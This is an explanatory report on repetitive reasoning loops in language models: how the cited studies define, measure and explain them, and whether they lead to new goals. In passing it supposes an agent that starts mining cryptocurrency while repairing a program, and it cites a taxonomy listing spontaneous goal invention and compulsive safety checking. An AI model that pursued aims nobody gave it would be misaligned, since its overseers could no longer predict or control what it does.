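# Repetitive reasoning in language models and whether it produces new goals

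## What is a reasoning loop, and why has it been called obsessive?

A reasoning loop is a stretch of a language model's written reasoning that repeats the same content without getting closer to an answer. Loops are a known fault of models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. Some loops repeat a single phrase word for word, while others restart a whole argument and fail at the same point each time.

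Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a clear example in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model, a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. Someone pairs off the twelve letters A to L at random, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and lists the six words alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then wrote that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order, rephrased this slightly, restated the question at some length, and came back to the two letters. By the end it was repeating little more than "the word is the two letters in order". A useful next step would have been to work out that if the last word contains G, no pair can have both its letters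 after G, but the model stayed in the loop. A run like that ends only when it hits the length limit, which Pipis and colleagues had set at 30,000 tokens for every reasoning model they tested.

### How a model produces text

Tokens are the units that a language model reads and writes: words, or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one of them and adds it to the end of the context, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions, each conditioned on everything before it:

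P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In a long answer, the model's own output soon makes up most of the context. If the model has written a sentence three times, all three copies are in the context when it computes the next token. The generation procedure keeps no separate record of what the model has already settled.

How the decoding procedure picks each token strongly affects repetition. The model gives each candidate a score u, and the procedure turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(u/t), where t is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two candidates have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. At 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely, and at 0.1 about 22,000 times. At a temperature of zero, the procedure takes the most likely token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and the OpenThinker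 run above used it. Without randomness, the model leaves a loop only if the growing context makes some other token the most likely.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace. The model produces it token by token, like any other output, and it may not report all of the computation behind the answer. Repetition in the trace is therefore only limited evidence about what the model was computing.

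Many small reasoning models learn to reason through distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) on text written by a larger one (the teacher). OpenThinker-3 1.5B is a student of QwQ-32B, which has about twenty times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The student learns to imitate its teacher's reasoning, including how the teacher goes back to check a step, and it may imitate some parts better than others.

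Some language models also work as agents, which use tools over many steps. An agent might run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. Its context then includes the results of its actions along with the text it has written. So an agent can repeat actions as well as sentences, and a repeated action can cost money or change something outside the model.

Agents can also be described as having goals, and this report uses three terms for them. An instructed objective is an aim that the system gets from the user, the developer or the task. In the contest problem, it is to find the probability that the last word contains G. A subgoal is an aim that the system pursues because it serves an instructed objective, such as counting the pairings in that problem. A new goal is an aim that guides the system's choices but serves no instructed objective. If a user asks an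 agent to repair a program and the agent also starts mining cryptocurrency, the mining is a new goal, unless the agent needs the money for the repair, in which case it is a subgoal.

### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Language models repeated themselves long before anyone trained them to reason. In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2 with a fluent article the model had written about a herd of unicorns in the Andes. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the opening of that article to GPT-2 Large but used a different decoding method, beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and favours those with the highest total probability. The model soon produced the name of Mexico's national university and then repeated it again and again.

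Holtzman and colleagues measured repetition by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages were repetitive, and under a beam search with 16 candidates, 28.94% were. The rate for human-written text was 0.28%. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.9 lowered the model's rate to 0.66%, though lower temperatures raised it steeply.

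This was puzzling because developers train such a model to give high probability to text that people wrote, so one would expect its most probable output to look like good human writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text is on average much less probable, token by token, than the text beam search finds. People repeatedly choose less predictable words, which carry more information. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that speakers avoid stating the obvious, so nobody would bother to write text made of the most predictable word at every point.

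They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, for nearly every phrase they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, described the same feedback for whole sentences and called it self-reinforcement.

Restoring randomness reduced repetition, but sampling from every possible token produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, repetition fell to 0.36%, close to the rate in human text. They doubted that larger models alone would fix the problem as long as developers trained them to predict one word at a time.

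That forecast is hard to evaluate because, although looping became less severe as models grew, the training data changed over the same years. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetitive output and repetition in the training data. When they kept the model from attending to repeated words during training, much of the repetition in its output went away. They argued that several earlier remedies had worked for the same reason, whatever their original rationale. By then developers routinely trained their models further on examples of instructions and good responses, a step known as instruction tuning. Pipis and colleagues credit the decline of looping to both better instruction-tuning data and larger models.

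Severe looping came back with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues compared several of them with instruction-tuned models from the same families, using greedy decoding on contest problems. In Microsoft's Phi-4 family, for instance, the instruction-tuned model barely looped, while the reasoning versions looped heavily. Some instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did loop, but the corresponding reasoning model looped more. The two types are not quite comparable, because reasoning models write far more text and so have more room to repeat themselves. The experimenters allowed for this by counting an instruction-tuned model as looping after half as many repeats.

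The reasoning traces used to train models are an obvious possible cause of loops. Good traces go back fairly often to check a step or abandon an approach that has failed, and a model that learns to do this can do it too often. The finding of Li and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, though they studied an earlier generation of models and a simpler kind of repetition.

### Obsessive-computational disorder

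The word "obsessive" comes from a different line of work, a classification of AI failures modelled on psychiatric diagnostic manuals. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), published in the journal *Electronics* in August 2025, groups 32 dysfunctions along seven axes. The epistemic axis covers failures of knowing, such as fabricated facts, and the cognitive axis covers failures of reasoning. The other five concern alignment with human intent, the system's representation of itself, its use of tools, the spread of harmful patterns between systems or between a system and its user, and the system's revision of its own values.

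Watson and Hessami place obsessive-computational disorder on the cognitive axis. Its symptoms are "unnecessary or compulsive reasoning loops", excessive safety checks, and paralysis by analysis. They rate its systemic risk as low, on a scale of low, moderate, high, and critical. They describe these ratings as presumed, and base them on how far a fault might spread or how badly it might corrupt the system from within. A fault rated low can still cause a model to run up a large computing bill or fail to answer an important question, even if it doesn't spread.

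Watson and Hessami call their psychiatric framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal" and say that it describes observable patterns of behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness or suffering. They borrow terms from psychiatry because the field has long experience in sorting persistent patterns of behaviour whose causes are obscure, and because a shared vocabulary may help researchers and developers compare incidents. The word "obsessive" therefore refers to behaviour that resembles human compulsion and is not evidence that a model experiences compulsion.

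It also doesn't supply a mechanism. Watson and Hessami suggest that the cause is training that over-rewards verbosity or thoroughness, under pressure for safety and detail. On their account, a model learns the habit and keeps it as long as the reward stays the same. This is a conjecture, since they built the taxonomy from existing literature and publicly reported incidents and ran no experiments apart from a small pilot study of whether raters agree on the labels.

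The conjecture is plausible for part of the entry. If developers reward a model for double-checking, it may well learn to keep checking work it has already checked several times. The conjecture does much less to explain the model that wrote "the word is the two letters in order" until the tokens ran out, since that repetition isn't a kind of thoroughness developers would want to reward. The older model GPT-2 is also evidence against it as a general explanation. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next token of web text, with no reward for thoroughness or anything else, and under greedy decoding it got stuck in a loop in nearly three out of four passages.

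One problem with the entry is that it covers several kinds of behaviour. A model may deliberate for too long while still turning up new considerations, repeat a safety check that was sensible the first time, or print one clause a thousand times. These may have different causes and need different fixes. As their illustration, Watson and Hessami cite a Reddit user's report from April 2023 that ChatGPT was stuck endlessly apologising or restating information. This was before the first reasoning models, so the repetition was in the replies and there was no reasoning trace to examine. The entry also overlaps with nearby ones. Endless repetition is one of the symptoms in the illustrative case for "recursive curse syndrome", which they rate as high risk. They acknowledge that their categories overlap and call the taxonomy a first pass.

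Watson and Hessami list the spontaneous invention of goals as a separate disorder on the same cognitive axis, and presume it to be riskier. A system that repeats the same reasoning for hours can easily look driven, and the word "obsessive" encourages that impression because an obsessed person usually wants something. The contest trace shows no obvious sign of a new goal, since every sentence in the loop is still about the letters in the problem. But one trace from a small model is weak evidence, and agents have far more ways to act on a goal that nobody gave them. It is still unclear what causes the repetition and whether a system stuck in it ever pursues anything new.

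## What forms do loops take, and how often do they occur in tests?

Loops differ in what the model repeats. In some traces, it repeats a block of digits or a sentence exactly. In others, it restates the same idea in different words, or restarts a whole argument and makes the same mistake. An agent that repeats an action instead of text is in an action loop.

### Repeated digits and sentences

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to calculate 1 ÷ 193 by long division to 250 decimal places. The digits repeat only after 192 places, and the model worked this out correctly, remainder by remainder. But when it began to write out the answer, it made a mistake within a few dozen digits, and soon it was printing the same block of 25 digits over and over. Duan and colleagues call this a numerical loop.

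In a statement loop, a model repeats whole sentences. In one example, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had to decide which of twelve people were lying, based on what each claimed about the others. The model found two assignments that fit, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. Both are correct, as one can check by hand, but the model reasoned that a puzzle like this normally has one solution and that it must have made a mistake. It wrote that it was "at a loss" and proposed another approach, which led back to the same two assignments. From there it repeated the passage word for word.

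Numerical and statement loops are both verbatim loops. They can begin after the model has solved the problem. Pipis and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning often reached the answer to a contest problem, started to present it, and got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Loops in lists can be harder to spot because part of the text keeps changing. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked E2B, a small model in Google's Gemma 4 family, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right. Every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans, although the numbers in front kept rising. The researchers call this a soft loop.

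### Semantic loops and repeated mistakes

A semantic loop repeats an idea in different words. OpenThinker-3 1.5B went through two semantic loops before its final verbatim loop on problem I-7 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is about six two-letter words.

In the first, the model wrote that the pair (D, C) gives DC, corrected this to CD, and then explained the ordering rule several more times in slightly different words. In the second, it kept rephrasing the question. It then began a more useful step, considering which pairs G could belong to, but this led it back to alphabetical order. Its sentences grew more and more alike until it was copying them.

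Pipis and colleagues cut the trace off where this last loop begins and had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue it five times under greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did, so the preceding text did not make a loop unavoidable.

Loops may often start as paraphrase and turn into copying. Duan and colleagues sorted the internal states that a model computes for each sentence into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content tended to fall together. In the statement loops they plotted, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied, and exact repetition came later.

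Pipis and colleagues also describe a trace in which OpenThinker-3 1.5B kept restarting. The model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22 (problem I-5). Such a number must end in an even digit, and the sum of its digits in odd positions must differ from the sum in even positions by zero or another multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, and the model correctly deduced that both sums have to be 18.

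The model then set aside the last digit, E. Because E is in an even position, the other three even positions should add up to 18 − E, but the model required them to add up to 18. The seven digits other than E would then total 36. They also total 36 − E, so E would have to be 0, which is not one of the digits.

The model detected the contradiction and went back. It correctly derived 18 again, made the same mistake about E, and reached the same contradiction. It repeated this cycle about five more times. The loop ended when the model made a second mistake and wrote that the odd and even sums add up to 36 − E, although it had earlier written the correct total, 36. This removed the contradiction, and the model then did a separate count for each value of E, using wrong sums (for example, 17 for E = 2, when the correct sum is 18 for every value of E).

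Each round of this loop contains several correct steps, so a reader who saw only one round would take it for ordinary checking. Small models fail this way quite often. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports the share of failed AIME 2025 traces in which the model kept resuming from a step it had already found to be wrong. The models were DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which learned to reason from text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83% for the 1.5B model (roughly 1.5 billion parameters) and 52% for the 7B model. With nucleus sampling, it was 48% and 38%. The share among all traces, including successful ones, could be much lower.

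### How researchers count loops

Researchers can't read thousands of traces of up to 30,000 tokens each, so they detect loops with automatic rules. Pipis and colleagues count a reasoning model's response as looping if any 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. This rule catches verbatim loops quickly. For example, a ten-token sentence repeated without a break meets it after about 220 tokens.

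The rule misses loops that restate a point in different words. Suppose a smaller version of it counts a response as looping if any sequence of four words appears three times. "The word is sorted. The word is sorted. The word is sorted." would count. "The word is sorted. Its letters go in alphabetical order. Whichever letter comes earlier stands first." also makes one point three times, but it would not count because no sequence of four words appears more than once.

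The full-size rule would also miss the repeated mistake about E, since six or seven rounds are well short of 20, even if the model uses the same words each time. It would miss the 41 entries of Volans too, because any 30 tokens of that list include several list numbers, which never recur in the same sequence. So the rates that Pipis and colleagues report are best read as rates of verbatim looping.

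Loosening the rule doesn't solve this. Lowering the threshold to ten tokens and ten appearances raised the rate for OpenThinker-3 1.5B under greedy decoding from 30% to 84%, and the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. The researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms. In one case, the same algebraic expression recurred in a calculation.

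Duan and colleagues use a separate rule for each kind of loop. A statement loop is a block of one or more sentences that recurs often enough to pass a fixed threshold. A numerical loop is a repeating block whose length, multiplied by the number of consecutive repeats, is more than 500. They chose 500 because none of their problems is supposed to need more digits than that. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros, and the rule would count a correct answer as a loop, at least from a model whose tokens are single digits.

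Other rules are much broader. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) flags a response if it meets any of four conditions: more than 20 self-correcting phrases, a repeated "Step 1" heading, other repeated step headings, or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. By this test, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of 960 attempts at AIME 2025 problems. Duan and colleagues got 3.33% for the same model on the same contest. The settings may also have differed, but the broad test probably counted a lot of harmless repetition. The flagged responses were correct more often than the others (25.9% against 16.1%), which would be surprising if the model had been stuck in them.

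*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures looping as the share of sentences that contain a word or phrase from a fixed list of "cyclic" keywords. This can catch semantic loops that exact matching would miss, but it also counts useful rechecking that contains a keyword and misses verbatim loops that contain none.

### Looping on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, for a total of 7,200 responses per model. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose.

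Under greedy decoding, the 1.5B distilled Qwen looped in 76% of its responses, the 7B version in 49% and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% and the 7B version in 10%. QwQ-32B, the teacher for both OpenThinker models, looped in 4%.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each contest paper by how often the model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. They then compared looping at temperature zero on the five hardest and five easiest problems in each paper. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. This fits their tendency to loop after finding the answer, since they find it more often on easy problems.

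The effects of size and distillation also appeared outside contest mathematics. Pipis and colleagues found them when they tested the Qwen and OpenThinker families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

All these percentages come from conditions that favour loops. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding and switched off the repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Most providers recommend running reasoning models at a higher temperature because the models loop at low ones.

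### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark of tasks chosen because they provoke loops. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks need long strings of digits: square roots, long division, and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four need the model to keep track of many interlocking facts or moves: the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path-finding on a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce from one another's silence. GPT-5 wrote the problems, which come with instructions to show every step.

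The looping rate depended heavily on the choice of problems. At a temperature of 0.6, the 7B distilled Qwen looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 (6.67%). It looped on 7.5% of a sample of 200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark.

Duan and colleagues also tested models through commercial services, using the providers' default settings. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.29% of LoopBench and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.71%. With thinking off, the rates were 7.43% and 6.71%. Neither model looped on the other two benchmarks. Both date from 2025 and have successors, so these figures may not hold for Google's and Anthropic's current models. The other services looped more often. With thinking on, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 looped on 16.14% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on 23.43%.

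Numerical loops affected every kind of model, including base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Statement loops were much more common in reasoning models. On LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced no statement loops, while the distilled reasoning model of the same size and family produced them on 37.14% of problems. This agrees with Pipis and colleagues' comparison of the two types of model, and the same caveat about length applies.

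Faulty problems may cause some of the loops. In one sample problem, the task is to find a shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each step changes one coordinate by 1, and apart from the start and finish, the path may not touch any point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. No such path exists, because each step changes the sum by 1, so any path from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 must pass through a point where the sum is 3.

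The same is true of one of the Tower of Hanoi examples. The model has to move 18 disks to another rod, and each disk may move only a fixed number of times, which is once each for disks 1 and 2. The smaller of those two has to move out of the other's way and then move again to join it, so one move isn't enough. The 32B distilled Qwen wrote that the problem was perhaps impossible, then that it might be missing something, and kept alternating between these two statements in the same words.

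Duan and colleagues screened their problems for precision and depth, but they don't describe checking that each one has a solution. A model that loops on an impossible problem has still failed, because it should stop and report that there is no answer. But its loop is weak evidence of how the model would handle a hard problem that can be solved.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family, but Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and size. They concluded that looping comes from how models generate text, not from limited capacity. They point to an 8B model, distilled by DeepSeek from a later version of R1, that looped on only 15.43% of LoopBench, far less than the 32B distilled Qwen.

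That comparison doesn't contradict Pipis and colleagues, because the two models have different starting points and different teachers. It is fairer to compare sizes within a family, and the results from LoopBench make this possible. These are the shares of problems on which models from two families looped at a temperature of 0.6:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
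| Distilled Qwen 7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 19.14% | 37.14% | 56.29% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |

Among the distilled Qwen models, the total falls with size, including at the other two temperatures that Duan and colleagues tried (0.1 and 1.0). In the Qwen3 family, the total barely changes because statement loops become less common as the models grow, while numerical loops become more common. The rise in numerical loops appears at all three temperatures.

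Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in the tasks. AIME problems have short numerical answers and rarely call for hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues probably saw few numerical loops. When only repeated sentences are counted, larger models in a family mostly loop less in both sets of results. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* also reports fewer repeated restarts in the larger model, though its figures cover only two sizes.

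It is less clear why numerical loops increase. Perhaps a larger model is more likely to attempt the full string of digits, while a smaller one stops early or fails in some other way first. Duan and colleagues don't test this.

The studies also used different decoding settings. Pipis and colleagues compared model sizes using greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, whereas Duan and colleagues always used a small penalty on open models. The penalty may have broken some loops that would otherwise have counted, and it may not have helped every model equally.

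Temperature affected looping more than model size did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the total loop rate for the 7B distilled Qwen from 92.07% to 18.71%, while going from 7B to 32B at a fixed temperature never cut the rate by more than about 25 percentage points. Most of the drop at the higher temperature was in statement loops, which fell from 61.43% to 3.86%. Numerical loops only halved, and in Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 19.71% to 38.86%.

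Differences in how loops are counted may also explain part of the disagreement, but it's hard to tell how much without applying both sets of rules to the same traces. The AIME results from Duan and colleagues can't settle this, because with 30 problems a single loop changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

### Other tasks and newer models

Outside mathematics, loops seem to occur more often in lists and other regular formats. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) studies models that reason about a story before writing a long review of it. Semantic loops in the reasoning accounted for 3,551 of 4,007 failures. About 96% of the loops occurred on three of the review criteria, all of which involve enumeration. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5%.

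*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares prompts that ask for prose with prompts that ask for structured output. With default settings, Qwen3-4B never looped on the prose prompts but looped on 21% of the structured ones. Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of the prose prompts and 16% of the structured ones.

Pipis et al. and Duan et al. tested only models from 2025 or earlier, but Lazaridis et al. tested four sizes of Gemma 4, which was released in 2026. They gave each size six prompts asking for factual lists, and ran each prompt eight times with thinking on and eight times with thinking off. Loops occurred in 46 of the 384 responses, or 12%. Four of the six prompts were rewordings of ones that had already triggered loops, so 12% is not a general rate for Gemma 4. With the original constellations prompt and thinking off, the E2B model looped in seven of eight runs.

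Thinking had no consistent effect on looping. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the 31B model to list the episodes of *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight runs with thinking on and in none with thinking off.

They also cut responses off at 1,536 tokens, which is too short for some loops to develop. When they allowed longer responses, the two larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens going back over a fact they couldn't recall, rephrasing it each time and never settling it. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping. Their main detector looks for exact repeats and for list entries that differ only in their numbering, so it would miss much of this.

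## Why does a model start to loop, and why does it not stop?

OpenThinker-3 1.5B loops far more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues infer that the student learned imperfectly and that such errors are a key cause of loops. To see how an error in learning could lead to a loop, they analysed one case mathematically and then trained small models on an artificial task.

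### When repeating is easier than moving on

At many points in a solution, a teacher model either takes the next step or goes back and restates something. The right next step depends on the details of the problem, so it is hard to learn. Restating is easy to learn because the words are already in the context. If a student model trained on these solutions can't tell which next step is right, it learns to divide the probability of moving on among all the plausible steps, while restating keeps its full probability. Pipis and colleagues call the result risk aversion, a term that describes only the pattern of choices.

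Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose the training data contain n kinds of context, all equally common. In contexts of kind i, the teacher takes a hard step aᵢ with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy step a₀, which is the same everywhere. Now suppose the student can't tell the kinds of context apart. It then has to use a single set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss:

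−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The student does best by matching the average frequencies in the data. This gives the easy step exactly the right probability, but in any given context the correct hard step is n times less likely than it should be.

Suppose the teacher takes the easy step with probability p = 0.3 and the correct hard step with probability 0.7, but the student cannot tell which of n = 5 hard steps is correct. The student then gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and each hard step 0.7/5 = 0.14. The hard steps are more likely in total, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely step, which is the easy one. If that step leads back to the same decision, the student picks it again and loops forever. Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 −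 p)/n, so with p = 0.3, three indistinguishable hard steps are enough.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets the student out of the loop, but slowly. If every wrong choice leads back to the same decision, the student needs about 7 visits (1/0.14) on average to take the correct step, compared with about 1.4 (1/0.7) for a perfect learner. Randomness ends the loop but doesn't correct the learning errors, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap when those errors are large.

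### The star-graph experiment

The calculation assumes that the student's probabilities are the same at every visit. A real model can also use the text it has written since the last visit, so it might detect the repetition. To test whether loops still appear, Pipis and colleagues trained a model with about 85 million parameters from scratch on a path-finding task.

The task uses a star graph, in which several chains of nodes, called spokes, lead out from a central root node. One spoke ends at the goal, and a separate start node leads to the root. Each training example lists the graph's connections, names the start and the goal, and then gives a walk between them. At each node, the walk moves one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

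Jumping back is easy to learn, since the model only has to copy the label of the start node. Moving on is also easy at most nodes, because there is only one way forward. At the root, though, the model has to work out which spoke ends at the goal. Pipis and colleagues took this part of the task from Bachmann and Nagarajan, who found in 2024 that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice. The training process causes the failure, since a model of this size is large enough to represent the solution.

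With five long spokes, the model often went back and forth between the start and the root under greedy decoding, as the calculation predicts. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a spoke at random. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the spokes, the model learned which spoke to choose at the root, did not loop and solved almost every case.

Another version of the model, trained on walks that sometimes went down a wrong spoke and came back, could escape its loops. At a temperature of 1, it found the goal 72.25% of the time, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, almost three times the 24.6 for a perfect learner.

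Smaller models looped even on short spokes. In a slightly harder version of that task, the 12-layer model did not loop under greedy decoding, but a 2-layer model returned from the root to the start about 10 times per case, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The training data was held fixed, so this tests the effect of size directly, and the result agrees with the finding that smaller models in a family loop more on contest problems. The small models also jumped back more readily than their training data warranted, which the proposition doesn't predict. Pipis and colleagues suspect that small networks are biased towards whatever is simplest to learn, but they haven't tested this.

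These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A padding error affected the first set of artificial models, and retraining them changed some numbers but not the main conclusions.

### Giving the student's text to the teacher

This explanation is harder to test on a contest problem because nobody can list every step a model might take next. In the closest test, both models continued the six-words trace from just before its final loop, and only the student got stuck.

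Pipis and colleagues also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, starting from the same point, and had GPT-5 check each one for insights that help solve the problem. GPT-5 found such insights in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 32 and 8. These results would be expected if the student gives the useful steps a low probability, so that they rarely appear unless sampling is fairly random.

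The trace about numbers divisible by 22 gave a more mixed result. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction about the last digit, E, it spotted the mistake immediately in all five runs. But the student's trace contains a second loop later. For E = 2, the student needed the sets of three remaining digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets (8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4), but then kept rechecking the last one instead of moving on to E = 4. When the teacher took over there, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop.

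The teacher was a better model, but it still didn't escape the loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the repeated failed reasoning already in the context may have led the teacher to loop too. Another possibility is that the teacher has learning errors of its own.

Swapping the model while keeping the text fixed gives causal evidence that the choice of model matters. But the two models differ in both size and training, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It also covers only two problems and one pair of models.

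### Making the same mistake again

Risk aversion doesn't explain the repeated contradiction about E, because in that loop the model moved forward each time but made the same mistake.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a star graph in which no step is hard to learn. The training walk picks one of five spokes at random, follows it to the end and, if it hasn't found the goal, returns to the start and picks again. The trained model came within around 0.05 of the correct probability, 0.2 for each spoke, but it tended to favour the same spokes on every visit. Under greedy decoding, it went down its most-visited spoke almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases. At the positive temperatures they tried, accuracy rose to about 99%, so a little randomness is an adequate fix when the learning errors are this small. At a temperature of 1, the walks were also no longer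 than the training walks.

Some of the model's persistence comes from what it has learned and not from copying its own earlier choice. Pipis and colleagues tested this by looking at the spoke that the model ranked second, which greedy decoding doesn't take. The second-ranked spoke stayed the same between consecutive visits 60.29% of the time, compared with 80.46% for the first-ranked spoke. Both figures would be around 20% if the model ranked the spokes afresh at each visit.

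They also made the training walks slightly less likely to return to spokes already tried. A model trained on these walks never revisited a spoke under greedy decoding and always found the goal. In this artificial setting, then, whether the model loops depends on how likely the training walks are to repeat an earlier choice when they return to the same decision.

Another version shows how making a mistake can make the model more likely to repeat it. There are ten spokes. The teacher picks the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student can't tell the spokes apart until it has tried one. After a wrong turn, it can recognise that spoke as one the teacher sometimes picks, so it gives it a probability of 0.125. It spreads the remaining 0.875 evenly over the other nine, at about 0.097 each, so the spoke that just failed is now the most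 likely single choice. The trained model looped heavily in this version. It solved 15% of cases under greedy decoding and 79.8% at a temperature of 1.

This could plausibly explain the contradiction about E. The student had already written out the faulty argument once, so it was specific and available, while the correct repair was one of many vague alternatives. But nobody has measured these probabilities in a real trace, and Pipis and colleagues say only that the trace is similar to the artificial case.

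### Why a loop gets harder to leave

In real traces, the chance of repeating grows with each round, rather than staying roughly constant as assumed so far. Pipis and colleagues tracked the probability of the most likely next token in both OpenThinker traces, and it rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun. This makes randomness much less useful for breaking the loop. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.999, the sentence recurs unchanged 99% of the time.

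Earlier work had found the same self-reinforcement in older models, but the star graph allowed Pipis and colleagues to test a cause. They added bad examples to the training data, so that one walk in a thousand only bounced between the start and the root. Without these examples, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however long the loop had lasted, but with them it climbed towards 1 in most traces. In the version without wrong spokes, at a temperature of 0.2, the bad examples raised the average number of returns to the start from about 6 to about 34.

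A rough calculation shows why so few examples are enough. In an ordinary walk, the chance of jumping back from the root six times in a row is at most 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007. That is lower than the share of walks that bounce forever, which is one in a thousand. So once the text contains six jumps in a row, it is more likely to be one of the bad examples than an ordinary walk, and the best prediction is that the bouncing will continue. The model correctly predicts what usually follows text like this, but in this case it produced the text itself.

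Ordinary training data also contain some text that repeats many times, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that real models learn the same behavior from it. The effect requires an existing loop. When they added repetitive examples to the training data of the model that never revisited a spoke, that model still never looped under greedy decoding.

### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues looked for signs of looping in the internal computations of two open reasoning models, the 14B distilled Qwen and Qwen3-8B. Their results are mostly correlations, but they come from real reasoning traces.

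One measure is entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. Entropy went up and down during normal reasoning, then fell abruptly to almost zero when verbatim repetition began. This drop matches the rising probabilities that Pipis and colleagues saw in OpenThinker.

Duan and colleagues also compared the model's internal state, a long list of numbers it computes for each token, at the same word in successive rounds of a loop. After several rounds, the states were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. This is not very surprising, because the same word with the same text before it should produce much the same state. But it does rule out the possibility that the model keeps changing substantially inside while its output repeats. Simple classifiers could tell looping states from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy.

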